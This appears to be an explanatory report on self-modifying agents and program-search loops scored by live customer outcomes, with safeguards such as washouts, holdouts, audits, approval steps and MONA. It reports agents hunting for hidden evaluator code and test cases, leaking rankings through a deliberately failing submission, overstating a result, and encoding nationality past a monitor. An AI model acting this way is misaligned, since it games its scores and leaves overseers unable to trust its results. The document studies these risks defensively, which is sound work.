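Comparing failed tasks should make the cause easier to find. Suppose one failed task needed the agent to search, edit, test and plan, and another needed it to edit, test, remember and format. If a single fault caused the first failure, a random guess at its source has a one in four chance of being right. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in editing or testing, so the chance rises to one in two.

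*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the original system kept fixed. The evolved versions added a lasting memory and tracked their own performance. Some of these improvements, developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, also helped with grading mathematics. In the main experiments, the agent could not change the evaluation or how parents were chosen.

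| System | Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Full Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 93.2% |

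The systems used different language models and starting agents, so the rows don't show which method is best. The 0% is also misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. Liu and colleagues did run the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same start and with the same budget, and it reached 73.3% on SWE-bench and 77.9% on Polyglot. The gap is only three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and much larger on Polyglot, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few repeated runs.

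These are large gains from changing only the code around a language model. They don't show that self-improvement speeds itself up, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say so about their own results.

### From the sandbox to live services

All three research teams ran their agents in sandboxes. The original system allowed limited network access, and Liu and colleagues allowed none. If an agent deletes the wrong files in a sandbox, the researchers discard the copy and start again from the same state. If it deleted them while working for a customer, the files might be gone, and the next candidate would start from whatever was left.

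The number of tests makes this worse. If all 80 children in a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine had attempted 60 tasks each, the run would have included 4,800 episodes. If one episode in a thousand did serious damage, a sandboxed run would lose about five test copies, while a live run would cause about five real incidents before anyone had chosen a winner. Reading the code beforehand would help less than it does for a scheduling formula, because many of the actions depend on the language model's output during the test.

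Live services also give a candidate more ways to affect its score. A coding agent in a sandbox can exploit the test files and its own records. An agent with email and a payment account could also influence the people who judge its work, or pay for help.

A test also becomes a live trial if the agent acts on outside systems, even if its designers didn't intend one. Liu and colleagues warn against giving self-modifying agents access to production systems or external services without a new safety review, because unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to trace or undo. An error in one agent's code can persist in all its descendants.

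Some developers have a person decide whether a tested change goes live. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes such a process for TaoLive's digital avatars. AI diagnoses failures and proposes edits, while a developer approves the plan, runs the evaluation and decides whether to promote the result. The first round of edits raised accuracy from 82.4 to 92.1 but cut effectiveness to 84.2. The second brought both to almost 93. Two further rounds made one or both worse, so the developers kept the second version. A loop that automatically promoted the latest version would have put the worse ones into service.

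Other systems improve themselves while in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent to evolve continuously at runtime. The agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, so there is no finished version for a person to inspect before it acts.

### From writing variants to running experiments

In the simplest program search, the proposer sees a few earlier programs and writes a new one. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 language models as proposers in this kind of search. The models that did best made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one promising area. Models that produced more unusual candidates did no better on average. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and could not run code or keep notes, so the results are a poor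 guide to how current agents search.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a system that replaces the single reply with a coding agent. The agent can read the whole project, run its program, and find and correct errors before submitting anything. It can also search a database of past attempts to see what worked. On the task of packing circles into a square, with the same total number of tokens, Vesper got better results when it produced fewer programs and reasoned longer about each one.

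*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island of the search its own persistent agent. The agent keeps its earlier work in one long conversation, which it summarizes when the conversation gets too long. It chooses which past program to build on and when to submit, and it can write and run up to ten experiments before each submission. It cannot see the evaluator or the test cases.

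One task was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. An agent generated 400 sequences of items and measured where the usual rule wasted space. It found that 58% of the waste was in bins with less than 20 units of space left, too little for even the smallest item. It then estimated how much space each bin would eventually waste, built a new rule from the estimate and tuned it on the sequences it had generated. Its first submission cut the excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

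To find out how much such experiments help, Peng and colleagues ran the same system without them. Each version could submit 90 programs per run, and the table gives average scores over five runs, where lower is better. The packing score is the percentage of bins used beyond the minimum, and the factory score compares how late jobs finish with how late they finish under an existing rule.

| Task and language model | Score with experiments | Score without | Cost with | Cost without |
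|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42 | 5.54 | $1.08 | $0.42 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46 | 6.30 | $4.48 | $0.56 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70 | 5.98 | $3.69 | $0.34 |
| Factory scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.970 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| Factory scheduling, GLM | 0.847 | 0.928 | $1.47 | $0.14 |
| Factory scheduling, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.981 | $1.72 | $0.13 |

Experiments improved the average in every row, and five of the six differences were statistically significant. Experiments also made each run about 2.6 to 13 times as expensive. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper version could match these results by spending the same money on more submissions. At equal cost, the agents with experiments still did better on bin packing, but the cheaper version was ahead at first on factory scheduling.

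In another test, the systems tried to recover 12 scientific equations from data. The agents with experiments recovered 11 and the agents without them recovered 6, counting an equation as recovered even if it had negligible extra terms. In this test, the agents with experiments also cost less in total ($6.54 instead of $12.12) and made fewer submissions (316 instead of 3,988). Each system ran only once per equation.

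If the results carried over to live scoring, the smaller number of submissions would be a safety benefit. In five of the six cases in the table, the agents needed at most 20 evaluations to match the final result of OpenEvolve, a conventional program search that had run for 180 rounds. At the 2,000 visitors per page that Ascend used, 20 trials would involve 40,000 people and 180 would involve 360,000.

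But it is unclear how well the results would carry over to real-world outcomes. The packing agent could generate realistic test cases because the task description explained how the items arrived. Nobody can describe a shop's customers so exactly, so a proposer would have to experiment on old records or a model of the customers, and its search would be only as good as those records or that model. Otherwise, it might ask to run its preliminary experiments on real customers, which the count of formal trials wouldn't include.

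### Keeping the proposer away from the scoring code

An agent that can run code can also look for the answers. Peng and colleagues examined the records of their runs for such attempts. On the packing and scheduling tasks, agents tried in three analyses to reconstruct the hidden test cases, for example by testing random seeds. One agent claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1% of its values were right, about what chance would produce. During the search for equations, an error message revealed where the evaluator was stored. An agent then searched the computer for the evaluator's source code and tried to load it, despite instructions to stay in its own directory.

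None of the attempts in the final runs succeeded. But in an earlier run, a candidate had found the training data because an error message revealed its location. Peng and colleagues replaced the affected set of runs and shortened the error messages. They acknowledge that the operating system did not block access to other files, so their restrictions were mostly rules, and they checked afterwards whether these had been followed.

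A stronger arrangement puts the evaluator out of reach. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, in which one agent or procedure writes candidates and a second agent periodically rewrites the instructions or code that guide this work. Both can submit candidates and read the results, but neither can look inside the evaluator, see the hidden test data or write an official score.

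The researchers tested this on a program that had to finish in as few processor cycles as possible. The full system reached 1,138 cycles without cheating. They then removed the software around the agents, which protects the evaluator and keeps the records. One of three runs still found a good program, at 1,167 cycles, but the other two cheated and produced no valid result. This supports separation only weakly, because there were just three runs on one task and the removed software did more than protect the evaluator.

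Protection may also matter more as models improve, because Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable models produced evaluator exploits more often. Vesper therefore has a separate agent inspect each program after scoring and exclude any that contain an exploit, so that later candidates don't inherit it.

Separation can protect only part of a live evaluator. Even if a company keeps the proposer away from the sales database and the code that compares two groups, the candidate still has to reach customers, because their response produces the score. An agent that never touches the scoring code can therefore still raise its score by misleading customers.

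### Choosing a trial for what it will change

A proposer that plans can submit a candidate for reasons other than its score. This happened in two of the packing runs in which Peng and colleagues had disabled experiments. In one, the agent first checked whether it would see the error message from a failed program. It then used part of its limited budget to submit a program that was meant to fail. The program simulated about 150 packing rules and returned their ranking in the error message.

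Here the trick wasted only some computing time. In a loop scored by real-world outcomes, a submission meant to fail could reach real customers before anyone noticed its purpose.

A proposer could also choose a trial to change the conditions of the next one. Suppose a shop normally makes 100 sales a week, and a small discount raises this to 105. In week 1, the proposer announces that the discount will start the following week. Some customers wait, so the shop makes only 85 sales in week 1 but 120 in week 2. The archive now holds a record score of 120, but the shop has made 205 sales over the two weeks, compared with 210 if it had offered the discount in both.

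Scoring each week separately would not prevent this. The announcement would get a bad score and the search would discard it, but it would already have had its effect. The remedy Krueger and colleagues tested, moving learners between environments, works by changing which learners selection favours. It may do little against a proposer that plans, because the proposer stays in place whatever happens to its candidates. New random groups each week should help more, as they did with the countdown timer.

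For this to happen, the proposer needs a goal that covers several trials, a record of what followed earlier ones and some ability to predict people or systems. It doesn't need to want to manipulate anyone. Designers already supply the goal and the record because they are useful. In *Hyperagents*, the agent that proposes changes can see earlier results and the number of rounds left, and its changes may aim at improvements many generations later. Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about how customers respond to sales.

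It is unclear whether a proposer in a live-scored loop has ever chosen a trial for its effect on later trials. Meta and Shopee have reported no such case from CORAL and Sortify, but this is weak evidence because a setting chosen for its later effects can look like any other setting in the results. GPT-5's requests for new chemicals did change what later protein experiments could test, but GPT-5 made these requests openly and people decided what to buy.

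### The limits of current AI researchers

Longer plans of this kind require persistence over many trials, which current models often lack when they work alone. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also gave the processor-cycle task to coding agents without AEvo. The prompts encouraged a long search, but the agents often stopped early once further improvements became hard to find. OpenAI's Codex found its best program, at 1,667 cycles, in round 4 of a possible 100. Inside AEvo, the same language model found its best program, at 1,138 cycles, in round 99.

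This is some evidence that such agents won't pursue long strategies for reshaping a market on their own, though the right software around a model can evidently extend its search. It is little evidence against simple strategies, because announcing a sale and then offering a discount takes only two trials, and the agents in *AgenticEvolve* designed useful experiments with fairly cheap models.

Models can also be wrong about their own results, like the agent that announced it had reconstructed the hidden test cases. In a search loop, a proposer's notes may be the main record of why it chose a trial, and later proposers may build on them. An agent can therefore unintentionally mislead the people running a search by describing a weak result as strong.

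## Warning signs, how to measure them and what to do

A proposer's notes can be wrong, so people who run a live-scored loop need warning signs they can check without relying on those notes. Each of the eight signs below bears on at least one of the six questions that help tell a search tool from an agent.

### Eight warning signs

| Sign | Question it helps to answer | How to measure it | Observed so far? | Innocent cause |
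|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects last after the operator withdraws a candidate | 3. Do trials alter later trials? | Keep comparing the candidate's users with a control group | Yes, for weeks or months at Microsoft | Users picked up a useful habit |
| Scores depend on the order of trials | 3. Do trials alter later trials? | Run two candidates in both orders on separate random groups | Indirectly: at Microsoft, experiments affected later ones on the same users | A holiday fell in one of the weeks |
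| Gains vanish on fresh users or sites | 4. Does selection reward changes to later conditions? | Retest the winner on people who have never been in a trial | Yes, but the known cases have other causes, such as luck or the quirks of one chip | The winner was lucky |
| The gap between proxy and live results grows | 1. Does the path from candidate to score leave the sandbox? | Predict each live result from the proxy and track the error | A large gap at Shopee, but no clear evidence of growth | Customers' habits changed |
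| The loop edits its own reward or penalties | 4. Does selection reward changes to later conditions? | Log every edit and rescore old candidates with the original rule | Yes, by design, at YouTube and Shopee | The original rule was a poor measure |
| Proposals depend on influencing the people or systems that do the scoring | 5. Does the proposer plan across trials? | Have an outsider read the reason for each proposal before its trial | Only in closed tests, where agents used a failed submission to get information | Persuading customers is the task |
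| An approval step or end date lapses | 6. Do winners stay in force without a separate decision? | Check live candidates against dated approvals every week | CORAL and Sortify promote automatically by design; neither company reports an accidental lapse | Staff were busy |
| Demand for traffic, money or access grows | 1 and 2. How far do trials reach, and do their outcomes matter? | Chart people exposed, money spent and permissions held each month | Yes, openly: CORAL expanded to more groups of users, and GPT-5 suggested new chemicals | Small effects need larger trials |

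None of these eight signs proves much alone. If each had a 5% chance of appearing by accident in any month, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about a third of months. It makes sense to respond to a sign by taking a measurement, and to stop the loop before measuring only if the possible harm is serious.

The gap between proxy and live results can mislead when the two measure different things. In Sortify's first run, the offline proxy measured a share of the ranking, while the live result was a change in sales. The offline gain exceeded the live gain by 21.8 points in round 2 and 32.4 points in round 7, yet sales had improved. Cheng and colleagues instead predict each live result from the offline one, and the error in that prediction is the better figure to watch. If it grows, either customers have changed or the search is finding candidates that exploit the proxy. Rerunning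 a few old candidates can show which. If their live results still match the predictions, customers probably haven't changed and the newer candidates are exploiting the proxy.

YouTube and Shopee deliberately let their loops edit rewards or penalties. Wang and colleagues let one part of YouTube's system write new rewards based on patterns it finds in viewing logs, such as longer watch times for videos that people share. Reviewers should check whether an edit changes which candidate wins. Under the scoring rule in Shopee's Sortify, with a penalty weight of 20,000, a candidate that gains 30% but breaks a limit by one percentage point scores 3 − 2 = 1. A candidate that gains 15% within the limits scores 1.5 and wins. If the loop cuts the weight to 5,000, the rule-breaking candidate scores 2.5 and wins. Sortify keeps a permanent log of such changes, so a reviewer could rescore past candidates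 with the original weight and find every decision that an edit reversed.

Someone has to read the reasons behind proposals to find the ones that depend on influencing the scorers. YouTube's system must explain each change it proposes, and the language model in *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason and a confidence level for every adjustment. A reader outside the team could flag any reason that depends on how people will behave in a later trial. But a language model's stated reason may not be what produced the proposal, so finding nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance.

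### A washout period

A washout period is the time after a trial when everyone sees the original version again. It shows how long the trial's effects last.

1. Randomly divide customers into a trial group and a control group, and compare them for a week before changing anything.
2. Show the candidate to the trial group.
3. Withdraw the candidate and keep comparing the groups until the difference disappears.

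In this example, each group has 100,000 customers, and about 5% of them buy something each week.

| Week | Trial group sees | Sales, trial group | Sales, control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 5,010 | 5,000 | +10 |
| 2 | Candidate | 5,600 | 5,000 | +600 |
| 3 | Candidate | 5,600 | 5,000 | +600 |
| 4 | Original | 4,600 | 5,000 | −400 |
| 5 | Original | 4,700 | 5,000 | −300 |
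| 6 | Original | 4,980 | 5,000 | −20 |

Chance typically moves the weekly difference between the groups by about 100 sales, so the groups were alike in week 1 and again by week 6. By the end of week 3, the candidate seemed to have added 1,200 sales, but the trial group then bought 720 fewer items than the control group, which leaves a real gain of about 480. A loop that scored the candidate at the end of week 3 would have recorded two and a half times the real gain.

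Carry-over can also be positive. If the trial group had kept buying more after week 3, the candidate might have reminded people to reorder something they needed, or it might have pushed them into a subscription that is hard to cancel. A washout measures how long the effect lasts, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

A similar design can test whether the order of trials matters. One group sees candidate A and then B, another sees B and then A, and a third sees neither. In the earlier countdown timer example, B gains three sales per hundred if it runs first but loses seven if it follows A, so the carry-over from A lowers B's result by ten sales per hundred.

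The main drawback of a washout is the time it takes. Three weeks would take up seven of CORAL's three-day cycles, though a company with enough customers can run the next trial on other people in the meantime. A washout also won't reveal effects that spread to the control group, and it can't undo permanent ones, such as customers leaving for good.

### A group that never sees a candidate

A holdout group never sees any candidate, so comparing it with everyone else can show the effect of the whole loop. The control group in an ordinary trial is less suitable for this because its members may join later trials.

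Suppose a service with a million users randomly sets aside 50,000 as a holdout. The loop then promotes ten candidates, each of which raised purchases by 1% in its own trial. Together they should raise purchases by

1.01¹⁰ − 1 = 10.5%

Over the next three months, 5.0% of the holdout and 5.2% of everyone else buy something each month, a relative gain of only 4%. Chance would typically move that gain by a little over one percentage point, so most of the recorded improvement doesn't exist. Some winners may have been lucky, or may have worked only while they were new.

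A holdout can also reveal harm that builds up slowly. Suppose each promotion raises the share of users who cancel each month by 0.06 percentage points. A trial with 20,000 people per group can't detect this, because chance typically moves the difference by about 0.14 points. Limits on the size of each change would also let it through. After ten promotions, 2.6% of users cancel each month instead of 2.0%, which is obvious in a comparison with the holdout.

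People in the holdout miss out on real improvements, and engineers have to keep the original version running for them. The comparison is also less reliable if the loop affects the holdout indirectly. Its results should stay out of the archive, because if the proposer has access to them, the search may start to favour candidates that do well on the comparison. The comparison would then no longer be an independent check.

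### Retesting the winner on fresh users

A retest is the simplest protection against selection on noise. Suppose a loop tries 20 messages on 20,000 people each. Of the people shown the original message, 5.00% buy, and the best new message appears to raise that to 5.45%. The team then stops changing the winning message and retests it on 200,000 people who have never been in a trial, showing it to a random half and the original to the rest. In the retest, 5.20% buy with the winner and 5.00% with the original, a gain of 0.20 points with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.39. The new message probably works, but its estimated gain is less than half the 0.45 points measured in the first trial.

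The team can test whether luck is the whole explanation by repeating the retest on 200,000 people who were in earlier trials. If the gain is again about 0.20 points, the first score was probably lucky. If it is 0.60 points, the earlier trials have probably changed those people in a way that favours this message. The comparison is fair only if the company chose the earlier participants at random, because otherwise they may be a different kind of customer.

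Retests can need a lot of traffic. In one live test from *A/B Agent*, a strategy raised the main metric by 1.12%, but the interval ran from −3.38% to +5.62%, so the strategy may have had no effect or made things worse. Confirming a gain of that size would take about 16 times as much data. Each round already gave the new strategy 10% of production traffic, so the test would have to run much longer.

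Shopee's seven-day test of Sortify's frozen setting was good practice, though Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the users were new to the loop. A retest also won't reveal a candidate that exploits all users equally; Ascend's urgent-sounding page, for example, won its separate test too.

### Scoring candidates without a live trial

Washouts, holdouts and retests all measure what a loop has already done to people. Off-policy evaluation tries to avoid the live trial by estimating, from records of an old program, how a new one would have performed. Wu, Herlihy and colleagues (2026), in *GrowthHacker*, describe the main methods. One of them gives each record a weight:

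weight = (chance that the new program would take the recorded action) ÷ (chance that the old program took it)

estimated score = average of (weight × recorded result)

Suppose a shop sent message A to a random 80% of its 10,000 customers and message B to the other 20%. Of the 2,000 people who received B, 120 bought something. A new program would send B to everyone. Each record of B therefore has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, and each record of A has a weight of zero, so the estimate is

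5 × 120 ÷ 10,000 = 6%

If the shop had sent B to only 100 people, six purchases would give the same estimate. But each record would have a weight of 100, so one more purchase would raise the estimate to 7%. The method is therefore unreliable when the new program behaves very differently from the old one.

Another method trains a model on the records and averages its predictions for the new program, so the estimate is only as accurate as the model. The doubly robust method combines the two methods, using the weighted records to correct the model's errors. Its estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct.

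These estimates take little effort and expose nobody to a bad candidate. But the records can't show how people would respond to a message that the old program never sent, and the main attraction of program search is that it produces new things. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for loops that choose among existing options. It also misses carry-over, because each record shows how a customer responded under the old program, before the new one could change that customer's habits.

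Wu and colleagues also had language-model agents rewrite the estimation code to reduce its error on public datasets. Their own system improved the estimates in 78% of cases, with a median improvement of 4.4% in those cases. This is modest evidence that agents can improve the estimates, but Wu and colleagues didn't use the improved estimates to guide a live search. Because these agents edit an evaluator, a company should keep them separate from any loop that the evaluator scores.

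Simulated users can react to things that no real customer has seen. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses them to help evolve the code of a recommender. A language model plays each user, based on a customer's history and a description of how active the person is, how closely they follow popular taste and how varied their interests are. A simulated user might complain that the list contains expensive electronics instead of cheap accessories. These complaints guide the next edit, but the score is still accuracy on past data. The system scored higher than other code-evolution methods, so the complaints seem to help the proposer.

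The loop also rewrites its own diagnostic tool. For example, if the simulated users complain about repetition, it can add a metric for variety. This is useful, but it resembles the warning sign of a loop editing its own reward, so changes to the tool should be logged in the same way.

Simulated users are probably better for rejecting candidates than for approving them. The messages that El and Zou trained on simulated readers also persuaded real people, so some kinds of influence transfer. A company could include simulated customers who are easy to pressure and reject any program that takes advantage of them. But a program could get a high score by exploiting quirks of the language model, and a simulation contains carry-over only if someone builds it in. Cheng and colleagues warn in *Let the Barbarians In* that generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators", which applies to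 simulated customers too.

### Independent audits

An auditor looks for exploits in a candidate that has already scored well. Ishibashi and colleagues measured the effect of the auditor in their Vesper system on the circle-packing task, where a program's score is the sum of the circles' radii. They used the cheaper of the two models below as the auditor. The table covers the runs in which the proposer could not consult the history of past attempts, and its program counts are averages over two runs.

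| Proposer | Audit | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

When the stronger model could consult past attempts, the auditor flagged 16.6% of its programs as exploits. Without an audit, the highest raw score was above ten billion, far too high to be valid for circles inside a unit square.

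The evidence that the audit improved the search is weaker. The audit used so much of the budget that the stronger model produced a quarter fewer programs. In the runs without an audit, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 when they reported the results, and the best remaining program was just as good. The audit may still be worthwhile on tasks where an exploit's score looks plausible, because a simple cut-off wouldn't catch it. These figures include only what the auditor flagged, so they don't show how many exploits it missed.

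If a program in a live loop uses a language model to write messages, the auditor should read a sample of the messages as well as the code, and check outcomes the score doesn't include, such as refunds and complaints. The auditor also needs the power to block a release, since a company can overrule a warning, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### Budgets, limits and human approval

A trial budget caps the number of people, the money and the time a loop can use. If a company allows 40,000 people a month into trials and thinks the worst likely candidate would harm 1% of them, it should expect the trials to harm at most about 400 people a month, even if every candidate is that bad. The budget takes few resources to run, but it also limits how quickly the search can find a good candidate.

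A loop that limits the size of each change also needs a limit on the total change. If it can raise a setting by 5% every three days, it can raise that setting by 63% in a month. CORAL and Sortify both prevent this with fixed outer ranges. A candidate can stay within every limit and still mislead the customers it reaches.

Budgets must also still apply after software failures. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) separates the rules a loop must follow from the parts it can change, and tests in a simulator how well the loop recovers from crashes. The loop reached the specified outcome after every crash tested, but it sometimes called the planner a second time. In a live loop, a repeated step might charge a customer twice, or expose a second group of people while the budget counts only one. The paper therefore recommends testing external side effects separately before extending the method to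 physical work.

Human approval of each promotion lets someone reject a winner before it goes into long-term use. The review need not be slow. At Sortify's pace of six rounds a day, spending ten minutes on each would take one hour a day, whereas before Sortify a single round of tuning took people one or two hours.

However, reviewers need information they can use. In interviews for *EvoMaestro*, eight experts explored a finished search with 50 programs. Several complained of too much information, and some couldn't tell which ideas the programs were using. One domain expert, a co-author, routinely copied code into ChatGPT to find out. In a study with 12 participants, an interface that summarized the idea behind each program improved understanding and reduced mental workload, but the study doesn't show whether reviewers would catch more exploits.

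Reviewers may also have to rely on safety code that no person wrote. According to Cheng and colleagues, AI agents wrote all of Sortify's roughly 98,000 lines of code under one person's direction. That presumably includes the code that limits Sortify's language model.

Approving promotions does not help people who have already been in a trial. Staff may also stop checking carefully or let a temporary exception become permanent. A sensible safeguard is to give every approval an end date and have the software return to the last approved version if nobody renews it.

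### Approving each step in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for what happens later, so a system can learn a plan in which harmless-looking early steps prepare an exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove that incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training choose actions differently:

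ordinary training: maximize (reward now + expected future rewards)

MONA: maximize (reward now + overseer's approval now)

The overseer, a person or another model, judges whether a step looks useful for the whole task without seeing the step's results. A system trained this way can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step helps.

In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a solution that was scored on those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it got lower scores on its own tests but did much better on separate, high-quality ones.

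In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This conveyed the nationality to the model in a form that the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, nationality had no such effect on the decisions.

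The third experiment was a simple game in which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the block going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirms from the original data that agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

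These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the loan model made after reading each summary, the hidden signals returned. Approval that ignores outcomes requires good judgement, which is expensive to get from people and hard to automate. When Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with a trained one, the agent in the best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It may have had too little time to learn, since Heath's runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

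MONA is difficult to combine with live-scored search, because the purpose of such a search is to learn from outcomes. An overseer could approve each candidate before its trial, and the loop could score the candidate on that approval and its own immediate result, so that it got no credit for what later candidates achieved. That might not be enough, because Krueger and colleagues found that selection after every step could still favour learners that had improved their own conditions earlier. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in training by reward, not in a search that copies and selects programs, so it is uncertain whether their result would carry over. Each trial would probably still need new random groups, as it would with context swapping.

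MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as a misleading message that produces an immediate sale. The system still has a reason to persuade the overseer, and a model that acquired other goals elsewhere might still plan across trials. MONA also keeps the system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

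### Rules for systems that keep changing

Regulators have also had to decide how to treat software that changes after its release. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration distinguished "locked" medical algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from "adaptive" ones, which keep learning in use. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers get changes authorized in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

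The agency's final guidance on such plans for AI software, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, but the guidance recommends limiting the plan to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

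The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that works with some degree of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so fixed systems can qualify too. Adaptiveness matters more under the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, because a substantial modification to such a system requires a new assessment. Changes that a system makes as it learns are exempt if the provider specified them in the original assessment and technical documents. The Act also requires developers of these systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is one kind of carry-over.

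Both approaches could suit a loop like CORAL, because an engineer can list its permitted settings before it starts. They suit open-ended program search poorly, because it is meant to find code that nobody has specified. A developer could still run the search in a closed evaluator and submit the winning program as a fixed product.

A live-scored search may test hundreds of programs on people and then release one that never changes. Rules about changes to the released product would not cover those trials. The AI Act has separate rules for testing many high-risk systems in real-world conditions. They require an approved plan and, in most cases, informed consent, and they normally limit testing to six months. But sales messages and video rankings are not usually high-risk under the Act, so these rules would not cover most of the live-scored searches that companies have described.
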